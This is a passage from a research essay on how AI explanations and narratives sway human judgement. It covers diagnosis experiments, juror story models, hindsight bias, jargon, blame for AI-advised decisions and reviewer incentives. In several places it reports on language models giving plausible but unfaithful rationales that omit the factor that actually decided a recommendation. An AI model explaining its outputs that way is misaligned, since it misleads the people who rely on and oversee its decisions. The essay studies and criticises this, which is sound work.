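The first two rows don't show that physicians are harder to mislead than lay people, because the two groups did different tasks. Comparing the primary care physicians with the radiologists is no more reliable, because the cases, the AI and the prompts also differed. None of these participants had a patient to question or examine, or faced legal liability for a mistake.

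Research on other conditions does suggest that expertise matters. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found that wrong AI suggestions about ear infections did not mislead the most experienced physicians, while the least experienced gained the most from AI support overall. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and did not significantly help experts. Together with Xu and colleagues' comparison of students and physicians, these findings are fair evidence that experts depend less on the AI's output.

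Bad explanations can still mislead experienced doctors. Among the groups whose average experience is known, the radiologists' was the longest, yet they followed most of the wrong diagnoses at the top of GPT-4's lists. In the CORA study, the 43 physicians who had completed their specialist training, 20 of them at least ten years earlier, abandoned more than a third of the correct answers that CORA contradicted.

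Among the Chinese students, explaining wrong advice did the most harm to the strongest. It lowered the probability of a correct answer from 25.5% to 15.5% for the quarter with the most accurate first diagnoses, and from 9.2% to 6.6% for the weakest quarter. Khanna and colleagues report that explanations left the strongest students 2.0 points worse off overall, and suggest withholding explanations from experts. But their own figures give a gain of about 0.4 points (73% of 4.2 minus 27% of 10.0).

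The able students had more correct answers to give up, while the primary care physicians in the skin experiment had very few. To measure how much expertise protects against abandoning a correct diagnosis, researchers would need to look only at cases each reader first diagnosed correctly, and compare how often experts and beginners changed those diagnoses with and without an explanation.

### Whether the reader can check the evidence

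One theory is that explanations help when they make an answer easy to verify, which could also account for the disagreement. Radiologists did better with step-by-step reasoning, which let them compare each claim with the scan, than with five brief justifications. But they followed wrong advice no less often than with the short standard output, so easier checking can't fully explain why they did better.

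In other experiments, people missed mistakes even when the evidence was visible. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes a study in which deliberately biased AI models reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. When the clinicians also saw which factors the models had used, their accuracy was still 9.1 points below its original level. One model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people, and its explanation highlighted body fat, which should have raised suspicion. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, told Michigan Engineering that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

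Evidence can also be accurate without establishing the diagnosis. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students examined chest X-rays with AI advice. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, correct explanations misled them into agreeing with it. The asymmetrical mole is a similar case, as are the CORA passages that were about the right disease or drug but did not support the answer.

The physicians in the CORA study could tell to some extent whether a passage supported the answer. They found a supportive passage for 71% of CORA's answers when CORA was right and they had been wrong, and for 48% when CORA was wrong and they had been right. Their judgement therefore failed for almost half of these wrong answers, even though the experiment required them to rate every passage. Chanda and colleagues propose a trial that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer,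 merely match its topic or contradict it, or with no passages. Such a trial could separate the effect of checkable evidence from the effect of a good answer.

### How often the AI was wrong

The AI's error rate partly explains why some summaries of an experiment are alarming and others of the same experiment are reassuring. Among lay people, written reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects held at other error rates, the reasons would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. For the Chinese students, who gained 6.3 points and lost 4.9, the threshold is about 44%. Both AIs were right much more often than that, so explanations raised average accuracy in both experiments, but they also made each AI error more harmful.

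These thresholds are only rough, because people might become more suspicious of an AI they saw fail more often. None of the five experiments varied the error rate while keeping the cases and explanations the same. Their error rates were fairly similar, apart from the lists of five diagnoses, so differences in error rate can't explain why step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists while GPT-4V's reasons didn't clearly help the primary care physicians.

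The wider literature may look favourable for the same reason. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 34 studies that explicitly assessed decision-making. Explanations had a positive effect in 23 of them, a negative effect in one, and mixed or neutral effects in the rest. Only six studies explicitly assessed safety, with positive results in two and negative results in two.

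An average can also hide which diagnoses improved. Across all four displays in the mole experiment, AI advice raised lay people's accuracy by 11 points on harmless moles and by 6 points overall. Half of the photographs showed melanomas, so accuracy on those must have risen by only about 1 point. With the advice, people mistook fewer harmless moles for cancer but missed almost as many melanomas as before.

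## How a coherent account makes the chosen option seem inevitable

In the mole experiment, GPT-4V defended a wrong verdict of melanoma by pointing out that the two halves of the mole did not match, which was at least partly true. But because GPT-4V's task was to explain the verdict, its text did not help readers imagine that the mole was harmless.

The opening section's imagined rejection of the diagnostic kit works in a similar way. It selects the missing prototype and the unnamed partner hospitals from a long application and links them to the consequence that no clinic could use the kit. It leaves out anything a reviewer might say in the kit's favour. A reader can agree with every sentence, become more confident in the rejection, and still not know how close the decision was.

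Psychologists studied most of these steps long before language models existed, usually with students or mock jurors. Their experiments show how a coherent account can affect people's judgement, but not how often this happens when people use AI.

### Evidence in story order

Pennington and Hastie (1987) argue in *Explanation-Based Decision Making* that jurors build a story of what happened and why, rather than simply adding up the evidence item by item. Jurors do this because witnesses describe events out of order and with gaps. They then look for the verdict that best fits the story, and from then on they rely on the story more than on the testimony.

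If a juror can build several stories, the juror usually accepts the most coherent one. Pennington and Hastie define coherence as completeness, consistency and plausibility. A complete story has all its expected parts, such as a motive and a consequence. A consistent story doesn't contradict itself, and a plausible one resembles things the juror knows happen. The juror should be less certain when a second story is also coherent.

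In earlier interviews, jurors who chose different verdicts had built different stories from the same trial. In a later memory test, people tended to say they recognised sentences that fitted the story behind their verdict, even sentences they had never heard. But they might have chosen the verdict first and made up the story afterwards to justify it.

To test whether stories cause verdicts, Pennington and Hastie played 130 students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences for the prosecution and 50 for the defence. They put each side's sentences either in the order of the events (story order) or in the order the witnesses had testified. The table shows how many students chose "guilty".

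| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

All the students heard the same 100 sentences, but the conviction rate varied by 47 points depending on which side's evidence was arranged as a story. When neither side had a story, 63% convicted. Conviction rose by 15 points when only the prosecution had one and fell by 32 when only the defence did. The order hardly mattered when both sides used the same one. These differences are rough, because each group had only about 32 students. A narrative explanation creates this imbalance when it arranges the evidence for one option and leaves the evidence for the other scattered through the file. The experiment isolated the effect of arranging facts, whereas a language model that writes an explanation also selects them.

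Students who heard both sides in story order were more confident than the others, whichever verdict they chose, although the theory suggests that two easy stories should have left them with more doubt. Pennington and Hastie, who had not predicted this, take it as a sign that the strength of the alternative story matters. People may also feel more confident when the evidence is easy to follow, even if part of it makes a good case for the other side. If so, high confidence doesn't prove that a reader has stopped considering the alternatives.

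Coherence can also distract people from where the evidence came from. Hastie and Pennington conclude in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* that jurors give too little weight to the credibility of sources and the strength of each inference. If a story has five links, each with an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A sixth such link may make the story feel more complete, but it lowers that chance to about 53%.

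Hastie and Pennington also watched four trial judges respond to two of the test cases. The judges built stories too, but spent much more time than jurors on credibility and on the links between evidence and conclusion. Four judges are too few to show that legal training protects people from a good story. The theory rests mainly on ordinary criminal trials, and Hastie and Pennington leave open which other decisions people make this way.

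### Reinterpreting evidence to fit a verdict

People's view of the evidence can change as they move towards a conclusion. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, gave college students a complex legal case with arguments on both sides. One dispute was whether an online message board was more like a newspaper or a telephone network. The students rated such arguments in isolation before they saw the case, and again after they had reached a verdict. Their ratings shifted towards the side they had chosen, so the emerging verdict influenced how strong the arguments seemed, as well as being influenced by them.

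Simon and colleagues (2004) describe a version in which Holyoak and Simon gave participants different information about one disputed point. As expected, this led more of them to favour the side their information supported. It also shifted their ratings of all the other points, including some unrelated to the new information. Participants were very confident even though the case was difficult. Most of the shift occurred before they committed to a verdict, so it can't have been only a way of defending a decision they had already announced.

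This suggests how a narrative might affect more than the facts it mentions. A reviewer who has just read that no clinic could use the diagnostic kit may take a vague sentence about "early trials" as evasion, but might have taken it as modesty without that paragraph. *A Third View of the Black Box* (Simon, 2004) argues that in legal decisions, both premises and facts come to give the chosen decision inflated support as a result.

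But the students in these experiments had no adviser telling them which side was right. They read arguments for both sides and produced the coherence themselves. A reviewer who sees only the word "reject" could likewise find reasons for it in the application. So even if people who read narratives undervalue the alternatives, the narratives may not be the cause. Testing whether they are would require comparing these readers with people who received the same advice without reasons.

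People can also revise a coherent view of the evidence. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports three studies, based on a legal case, in which the shifts followed the same pattern when the researchers changed the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof, and among participants with different attitudes. When participants changed their preferred verdict, they re-evaluated the facts to fit the new one, so the evidence tended to look one-sided to them both before and after the change.

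### Explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

In 1977, Lee Ross and colleagues had people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explain an event in the patient's later life, such as a suicide. The researchers then revealed that they had invented the event and asked how likely it was. People who had explained an event considered it more likely than people who had not, even if they had known from the start that it was hypothetical. A person who looks for causes of a suicide will find some in almost any troubled life, but may not look for causes of a recovery.

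People can also keep believing an explanation after its evidence has been discredited. In 1980, Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross showed people two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. Many participants still believed in the connection after learning that both cases were fictitious, and writing an explanation for it seemed to strengthen this tendency. If AI narratives have a similar effect, correcting a false claim in one may not be enough to undo the judgement it supported.

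In both studies, however, the participants produced the explanations themselves. People who only read an explanation have not searched their own knowledge for supporting facts, so they may find it less convincing. But someone who tries to explain a bad recommendation may fail and become suspicious, and a reader given a ready-made explanation has no such chance to notice the problem.

Baruch Fischhoff measured the sense of inevitability more directly in 1975. Participants read a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The war could have ended in victory for either side, or in a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. People who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34%. Those who were told that the British had won judged, from the facts in the account, that a British victory had been 57% likely. Fischhoff told other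 groups that the war had ended differently, and each group tended to consider the outcome it was given more likely. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts people considered relevant. The effect remained even when participants were asked to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

Fischhoff used the term "creeping determinism" for the tendency to see a known outcome as having been inevitable. The people in his experiment were told the outcome but not how it had come about. A recommendation without an explanation might therefore be enough to make an option seem inevitable, and a narrative would only add to the effect. But a recommendation is less final than an outcome, because a reviewer who reads "reject" knows that the proposal could still pass. The experiment more closely matches the situation of someone who examines the file after the proposal has been rejected.

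### Reasons with little in them

A reason can influence people even when it contains no information. Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz (1978) had researchers ask people at a library photocopier to let them go first. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 9 of 15 people agreed without being given a reason, and 15 of 16 agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. The empty reason "because I have to make copies" worked about as well, with 14 of 15 people agreeing.

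The advantage of the empty reason over no reason in this famous result comes from just five people. It also disappeared when the favour was larger. With 20 pages to copy, 24% agreed when given no reason, 24% when given the empty one and 42% when told about the rush. People apparently paid attention to the content of the reason when agreeing was more inconvenient.

When Valerie Folkes partially replicated the photocopier study in 1985, people paid attention to the reason even for small favours. They were less willing to give way to someone who simply did not want to wait than to someone with a problem beyond their control. People may also let a stranger use a photocopier out of politeness, without having to believe the reason given. The original study is therefore weak evidence that readers of AI explanations will accept any text containing the word "because".

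Studies of technical language provide better evidence. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. One question was why some sweets give off sparks when crushed. A circular answer was that crushing them "can result in visible light". In the jargon version, charged leptons collide and release electromagnetic waves, which doesn't help most readers understand why the sparks occur.

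The researchers either added jargon to an explanation or replaced ordinary words with it. They did this with circular explanations, minimal ones, and complete ones that described each step from cause to effect. The table shows how the average ratings changed.

| Explanation | Satisfaction without jargon | Satisfaction: jargon added / replacing words | Comprehensibility: jargon added / replacing words |
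|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 / +0.40 | −0.10 / −0.48 |
| Minimal | 3.91 | −0.02 / −0.31 | −0.60 / −0.94 |
| Complete | 4.40 | −0.08 / −0.39 | −0.55 / −0.83 |

The changes of 0.10 or less could be due to chance. Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, and when it replaced ordinary words, it also made them harder to understand. Even with added jargon, a circular explanation scored about 3.5, well below a complete one in plain language.

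Cruz and Lombrozo argue that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that an unfamiliar term fills it. Readers rated circular explanations as having fewer gaps when they contained jargon, and this largely explained why readers found them more satisfying. The effect occurred even with invented words such as "dryholysis", so it did not depend on learning anything from the terms. Jargon also made the source seem more expert. But it did so for complete explanations too, without making them more satisfying, so perceived expertise can't explain the whole effect.

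An AI's rationale for a rejection could have this kind of gap. "The project lacks implementation readiness" sounds like a finding, but it may mean only that the project is not good enough to pass. Cruz and Lombrozo warn that models may learn to use jargon because people like it, although they did not test AI-generated explanations.

They did test two ways of correcting the impression. In one experiment, participants had to answer a follow-up question that required the complete explanation. In another, they had to explain the phenomenon themselves. Both tasks weakened the appeal of jargon, and writing an explanation roughly halved it, from a difference of about 1.1 points to 0.5. This looks like the opposite of what Ross and colleagues found, but their participants could easily think of causes for a suicide, whereas someone who tries to explain sparks with "charged leptons" soon discovers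 that they can't.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested AI explanations on language models rather than people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judged forecasts of a French household's electricity use, sometimes with a narrative based on SHAP scores. Over five tasks and 2,730 judgements, the narratives did not improve accuracy. A control with uninformative text indicated that the presence of text raised the models' confidence, whatever the text said. When the input data were abnormal, narratives seemed to make the models worse at flagging unreliable forecasts.

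These results can't show how people would react, and the effect on confidence varied. In the first task, adding a narrative to the full numerical information raised average confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5, which could be chance. The result for abnormal data is more worrying, because a narrative made a bad forecast look normal. Lukassen and colleagues cite experiments with people by Shymanski and colleagues, in which users found empty explanations as satisfying as useful ones.

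### What experiments with AI advice have measured

The claim that AI narratives make the advised option seem inevitable is an inference from related findings. None of the AI-advice experiments in the earlier sections tested whether the advised option seemed more inevitable after a narrative than after a bare recommendation. They also did not count the alternatives people had considered or test whether people would later revise their decision when new evidence arrived.

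The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from the Chinese medical students who divided 100 percentage points among five diagnoses. When a student had been wrong and GPT-4o was right, students left an average of 25.4 points on the other four diagnoses after advice without an explanation, and 11.6 after advice with one. Explanations therefore led students to give less weight to the alternatives, including the correct diagnosis when GPT-4o was wrong. This resembles what Fischhoff measured, but the students may simply have trusted GPT-4o more when it gave reasons. They could also still see all five diagnoses, whereas readers of most AI narratives would have to think of the alternatives themselves.

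In the 2025 analysis by Lane and colleagues, MIT Solve reviewers agreed more with narratives that were persuasive and consistent across the five criteria. This fits the story model well, since consistency is one reason jurors accept a story.

The analysis doesn't establish that coherence caused the agreement. The experiment randomly assigned whether reviewers saw narratives, but not how coherent those narratives were. GPT-4 could probably write a more persuasive rejection of an obviously weak project, which reviewers would have rejected more readily anyway. Consistent criticisms may also reflect a weak proposal. GPT-4 assessed each criterion with a separate prompt, so five matching criticisms may mean that the proposal had a serious fault that affected all five. Reviewers who received recommendations without narratives also saw a verdict on each criterion, so they could notice that the verdicts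 agreed without reading any explanation. A better test would give reviewers the same proposal and verdict with either a coherent narrative or a disjointed version of the same points.

According to Wright, the 2026 revision of the study warns of an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which a convincing rationale makes people feel they understand a decision. The term comes from earlier research in which people thought they understood everyday devices until they had to explain how the devices worked. Cruz and Lombrozo borrowed their two corrective tasks from this research. The same method would work for MIT Solve, which could hide the paragraph and ask reviewers to explain the rejection in their own words.

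Reviewers also had little chance to see that the verdict could have been different. In the 2024 version, Lane and colleagues note that GPT-4 may assess the same proposal differently on another run, and that the 75% threshold for passing was "somewhat arbitrary". But reviewers read the reasons from a single run. If they had read reasons from ten runs, some of which favoured the proposal, they might have seen how close the decision was.

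A good case for one option doesn't imply that the alternative is weak. The causal-inference specialists were choosing between two defensible options, and they usually chose the one an AI agent argued for. A coin flip had decided which one the agent argued for.

### When coherence helps the reader

A written explanation can contain contradictions that a bare "reject" cannot. Pennington and Hastie point out that jurors use their knowledge of how stories work to recognise when an important piece is missing. If GPT-4 writes that a project has no prototype and then criticises the results of its clinical trial, an attentive reviewer has a reason to open the application. Participants in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments were also fairly good at noticing flaws in explanations when the language was plain. They found circular explanations less satisfying than complete ones and saw more gaps in them.

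In ESSEC Knowledge's podcast, Ayoubi recalls that the MIT Solve researchers originally expected narratives to stimulate people's thinking and lead to better decisions. The 2024 version argues that a rationale that conflicts with a reviewer's first impression can prompt a closer look at both. This is most likely to happen if the reviewer already has an impression of the proposal. It also depends on the kind of mistake. A reader may notice a contradiction in the text, but a rationale for rejection can be consistent even if it omits a prototype described in an attachment.

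Coherence can also be evidence that a conclusion is true. If several witnesses who have never met describe the same car, the simplest explanation is usually that they saw it. In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, Simon and Read (2023) regard reasoning by coherence as generally adaptive, though biases can overwhelm it. People who ignored coherence would make many more mistakes than people who sometimes trusted a coherent account too much.

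How much a reader should infer from coherence depends on how often wrong conclusions come with coherent accounts. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds, the probability that the advice is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(coherent | right) / P(coherent | wrong)

Suppose a human adviser is right 70% of the time and gives a coherent account in 60% of cases when right but only 20% when wrong. A coherent account then triples the odds that the advice is right, from 7:3 to 7:1, so the reader's confidence should rise from 70% to 87.5%. Now suppose a language model is also right 70% of the time, but gives a coherent account in 95% of cases when right and 90% when wrong. Its coherent account should raise the reader's confidence only from 70% to about 71%.

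Listeners in the experiment with financial questions benefited from treating a rich explanation as a sign of knowledge. This habit is sensible in most conversations, but someone who applies it to a language model will become too confident.

Agreement among GPT-4's five assessments of a proposal is similarly weak evidence, because the same model read the same application each time and could repeat the same misunderstanding. Agreement between the narrative and the application is stronger evidence, because the applicants wrote the application without knowing what the narrative would contain. If, according to the narrative, the applicants name no partner hospital, but the reviewer finds three in the budget, the narrative loses one of its supporting claims, however well the rest fits together.

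## Who answers for a decision made on an explained recommendation

If the reviewer never opens the budget, the applicants lose their chance because of a false claim that no person wrote. The reviewer still made the decision, since GPT-4 could only make a recommendation. Whether the applicants can fairly blame the reviewer depends partly on what the reviewer knew or could have found out, and an explanation changes both.

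### The argument that responsibility requires reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that a person who makes a decision using an AI's recommendation often needs an explanation of that recommendation to be morally responsible for the decision. A person is responsible, in their sense, if it would be fitting for others to praise or blame them. In their example, a human resources manager named Herbert uses a program that ranks job applicants, and it ranks April, a Black woman, last because of her race and sex.

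If the program rejected April by itself, there might be nobody to blame. Baum and colleagues object to this partly because people who expect blame have a motive to be careful. They also think someone should owe April an apology, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, because people built and chose the program that harmed her. They concede that it might help if someone could state the reasons for the decision and regret them, even without being open to blame.

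The developers, or the managers who bought the program, seem more obvious people to blame than Herbert. But many people contributed to the program, perhaps none of them could have foreseen this ranking, and the program may be the least biased one anyone could build. Baum and colleagues therefore want a person to make each decision, except where the stakes are very low or there is no time to hand the decision to a person, as when a self-driving car is about to crash. The MIT Solve reviewers worked against a countdown and had enough time to approve a recommendation, but often not enough to find out whether it was wrong.

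Herbert must also meet what philosophers call the epistemic condition. People are responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the relevant description. Someone who switches on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for switching on the light but not for the death. If Herbert follows a bare recommendation, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. He would know if the explanation mentioned her race. He might suspect it if the explanation mentioned her college and postcode and he noticed that the college is historically Black.

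Yet Herbert knows he is rejecting someone for reasons he hasn't seen, and people can be reckless without knowing exactly what harm they are doing. The example avoids this objection because the program is accredited, which gives Herbert good reason to think it unbiased. If nobody had vetted the program, April could blame him for trusting it at all.

Baum and colleagues also consider a case in which Herbert and the program disagree. Herbert puts April in his top three for good but inconclusive reasons, such as her grades at Yale and her work abroad, and the program leaves her out. The program may be biased, or it may have detected that applicants with her strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without its reasons, Herbert can't tell which, so it would be arbitrary either to keep April or to drop her. With them, he could work out whether he and the program disagree about the facts or about how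 much the facts should count. Baum and colleagues concede that a track record can sometimes settle the matter, but it is hard to establish how often someone has picked the best applicant.

### Reasons that are plausible but wrong

Baum and colleagues want explanations to refer to information that contributed to the recommendation, "and not to confabulations". They accept approximations, such as one from a simpler model that makes nearly the same recommendations for similar applicants. A language model's narrative about its own recommendation seldom comes with a test of how well it matches the model's behavior, and it may leave out the deciding factor.

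Suppose Herbert reads in a narrative that April has managed fewer people than the other candidates. This is true, but the program would not have counted it against a white man. Herbert checks the claim, agrees that it matters and rejects her. He can answer for preferring experienced managers, because he considered that reason himself. But he is still in no position to know that he is helping to discriminate. He may also be less likely to suspect it than if he had seen only a ranking, because then he would have been aware that he didn't know the reasons. To discover the problem, he would have to compare how the program treated similar candidates.

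Now suppose the claim about April's experience is false and her CV shows that it is. Herbert could have known this, so April can blame him for not looking. The explanation has made him easier to blame, even though it gave him no true information about the recommendation.

Herbert might reply that he had no idea such explanations could be unfaithful. Baum and colleagues accept that when a decision-maker lacks the necessary background knowledge, someone else may be indirectly responsible for not providing it. In Herbert's case, that would probably be his employer.

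### Blame without control

In 2022, Gabriel Lima and colleagues argued that explanations can misdirect blame in two ways, both of which developers could exploit. A system that explains itself may look like an agent that deserves blame, which draws attention away from its developers. Explanations may also give the false impression that the people subject to a decision had control over it. For example, a patient who received reasons and did not object can seem to have accepted a decision they could not have changed.

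Baum and colleagues ask when a person deserves blame, while Lima and colleagues ask whom people will blame in practice, so their claims are compatible. Someone who knows the reasons for a decision but has no power over it does not deserve blame, but people may still blame them because they are easy to find.

In *'Let Me Explain'*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) studied loan consultants at a large German bank over six years, during which an AI decided on loans. The consultants had to explain its decisions to customers but could not overrule them. The bank gave them a short list of rules that approximated the AI's reasons. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) reports that the list might cite an "unstable financial situation" for a customer with a steady income and no open loans.

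Many consultants could not make sense of such reasons and feared losing their customers' respect if they admitted it. They cited familiar reasons instead, such as a weak credit history, even when these did not reflect the AI's rules. Customers noticed that the reasons did not fit their finances, and some moved to another bank. So people also give plausible but unfaithful explanations when they have to present a decision they didn't make as their own.

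### What accountability does to thinking

In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that having to justify a judgement improves thinking only under certain conditions. People are most likely to criticise their own reasoning if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and how they decide, and whose views they don't know. If they know the audience's views, they tend to shift their own to match. If they learn that they must justify a choice only after committing to it, they tend to look for reasons why they were right.

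A narrative explanation could save people much of the work of defending a choice they have already made. If a manager asks for reasons after a reviewer has rejected an application, the reviewer can hand over GPT-4's paragraph. The paragraph is less useful if the reviewer knows before deciding that the manager will have read the application and will ask about its strengths.

In the research that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed, process accountability tended to make people weigh evidence more evenly, while outcome accountability gave them more reason to defend a choice that was going badly. But in a later ten-month forecasting tournament with over a thousand participants, outcome accountability improved accuracy more than process accountability did, and the gap grew over time. Process accountability did more to help forecasters share useful knowledge. Unlike forecasters, who find out whether they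 were right, MIT Solve's reviewers rarely learn what a rejected project would have achieved, so their managers have little choice but to ask about the process.

Psychologists have also tested whether accountability makes people check automated advice. Skitka's *Automation* distinguishes omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid didn't report it, from commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In one experiment, 80 students monitored a simulated flight, half of them with an automated aid. Those with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their other instruments never were. The aid gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and the students obeyed 3.9 of them on average. It also failed to report six events, of which these students missed 2.4, while students without an aid missed 0.2. Students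 with the aid still did better overall, giving 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7, because the aid was usually right.

In 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that people made fewer such errors when held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports this finding directly after a study of clinical decision support, but the finding came from a simulated flight task.

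Other results are mixed. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students had to identify targets with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors only if they were not held accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

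None of these aids gave written reasons for its advice. The experiments suggest that accountability can make people check advice that comes without reasons, but people who are also given a justification may feel less need to check. In a field experiment described in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers decided more accurately and fairly when the researcher encouraged them to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. Making clear that staff are expected to question the advice may therefore help even in ordinary office work.

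### Whether explanations shift responsibility to the AI

Accountability should matter less to people who feel that the decision belongs to the AI. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested whether explanations encourage this feeling. They had 200 people judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000 and recorded when an AI's assessment changed their minds. About half of the participants also saw an explanation based on SHAP scores. The researchers altered the input data so that the AI was right only half the time.

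In the study's statistical model, participants who found the AI more transparent assigned it more responsibility, and those who assigned it more responsibility gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one more often. Perceived transparency was also directly linked to fewer such mistakes, but its indirect links to more of them, through responsibility and trust, were stronger. On average, participants abandoned a correct judgement about once across the 12 tasks and corrected a wrong one 0.6 times.

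This is weak evidence that the explanations shifted responsibility. The explanations were randomly assigned, but perceived transparency was only measured. The explanations raised perceived transparency modestly, and the correlation between receiving them and assigning responsibility to the AI was 0.10, which could easily be chance in a sample this small. Participants also answered the survey after the 12 tasks, so those who had followed the AI most may have been accurately reporting that it determined the outcome. One survey item asked about the AI's "responsibility (contribution)", which could mean who did the work rather than who deserves the blame.

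The evidence about narratives is even more indirect, because a fluent paragraph reads more like a colleague's opinion than a list of scores does. Matschak and colleagues recommend testing explanations in natural language. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) offers a hint that seeming like a colleague matters. Among more than 1,200 managers, calling the AI an employee reduced the number of errors they found by 18%, lowered the accountability they assigned to individuals by 9 percentage points and raised the accountability they assigned to the AI by 8 points. But the study was by a consulting firm's research institute, and it tested a label rather than an explanation.

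### Choosing not to see the reasons

Some people would rather not have an explanation. In the main experiment of *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for an American lender. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that 2,512 people reviewed pairs of real $10,000 loan requests from unemployed borrowers. In each pair, the AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow its recommendation or override it and approve both loans, and some earned a bigger bonus if the borrower repaid.

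In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than others to look at the scores and less likely to look at the explanations. When the study drew attention to checking for fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than participants with neutral pay. This gap almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' demographic information, so these participants were not just saving time.

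Participants had something to lose by looking at the explanations. When these showed that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profitable recommendation. Whether overriding it improved the decision depends on how the decision is judged. The lender would probably lose money, but the borrower would not be denied a loan because of race or sex.

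The participants with repayment bonuses avoided explanations, because not knowing protected them better. This suggests that people don't value explanations mainly as cover, since these participants had a profitable and possibly unfair choice to justify and should have wanted cover most. Their ignorance is no excuse under Baum and colleagues' condition, which requires only that a person was in a position to know. A faithful explanation can therefore make people responsible even if they choose not to read it.

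Chan's result is still compatible with people using narratives to protect themselves from blame. Chan's explanations could expose discrimination, whereas the loan decisions that Arcuschin and colleagues studied came with reasons that seldom mentioned religion, even when it had changed the decision. A loan officer has little to fear from reading such reasons and may gain something by putting them on file. Chan also found that avoidance faded when the explanations were presented as purely financial, which fits this account. But that finding shows only that people were less reluctant to read the explanations, not that they wanted them for protection.

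Chan's second experiment removed the conflict between profit and fairness, and people still undervalued explanations. An AI had rated a loan as high risk, possibly because of the borrower's two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They were then told that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because they could now discount the rating if the gap was the reason for it, but they offered 25.6% less than before. Their offers rose, by 23.7%, only when they were led through this logic step by step. People may therefore pass up explanations that would have helped them make a productive override.

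### Why careful checking becomes expensive

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that researchers have largely neglected how incentives shape people's use of AI. It also notes that following AI advice takes almost no effort, unlike thinking independently. An employer could try to correct this imbalance by paying people for accurate decisions. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that this gets more expensive as the AI improves, because reviewers spend a growing share of their effort confirming answers that were already right.

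A simple version of the model comes from Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. Let *m* be the probability that the AI makes a mistake, and let the reviewer choose an effort *e* between 0 and 1. The reviewer catches a mistake with probability *e*, and the effort costs the reviewer the equivalent of *e*²/2 euros. The final answer is wrong only if the AI makes a mistake and the reviewer misses it. With a bonus of *R* euros for each correct answer, the reviewer's expected gain is:

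*R*(1 − *m*(1 − *e*)) − *e*²/2

This is highest when *e* = *Rm*. To get half of the maximum effort, the employer must therefore offer a bonus of 0.5/*m* euros.

| AI error rate | Bonus per correct answer | Expected pay per decision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | €5 | €4.75 |
| 1% | €50 | €49.75 |
| 0.1% | €500 | €499.75 |

The effort costs the reviewer only 12.5 cents each time. Nearly all of the money the reviewer is paid is for answers the AI would have got right anyway.

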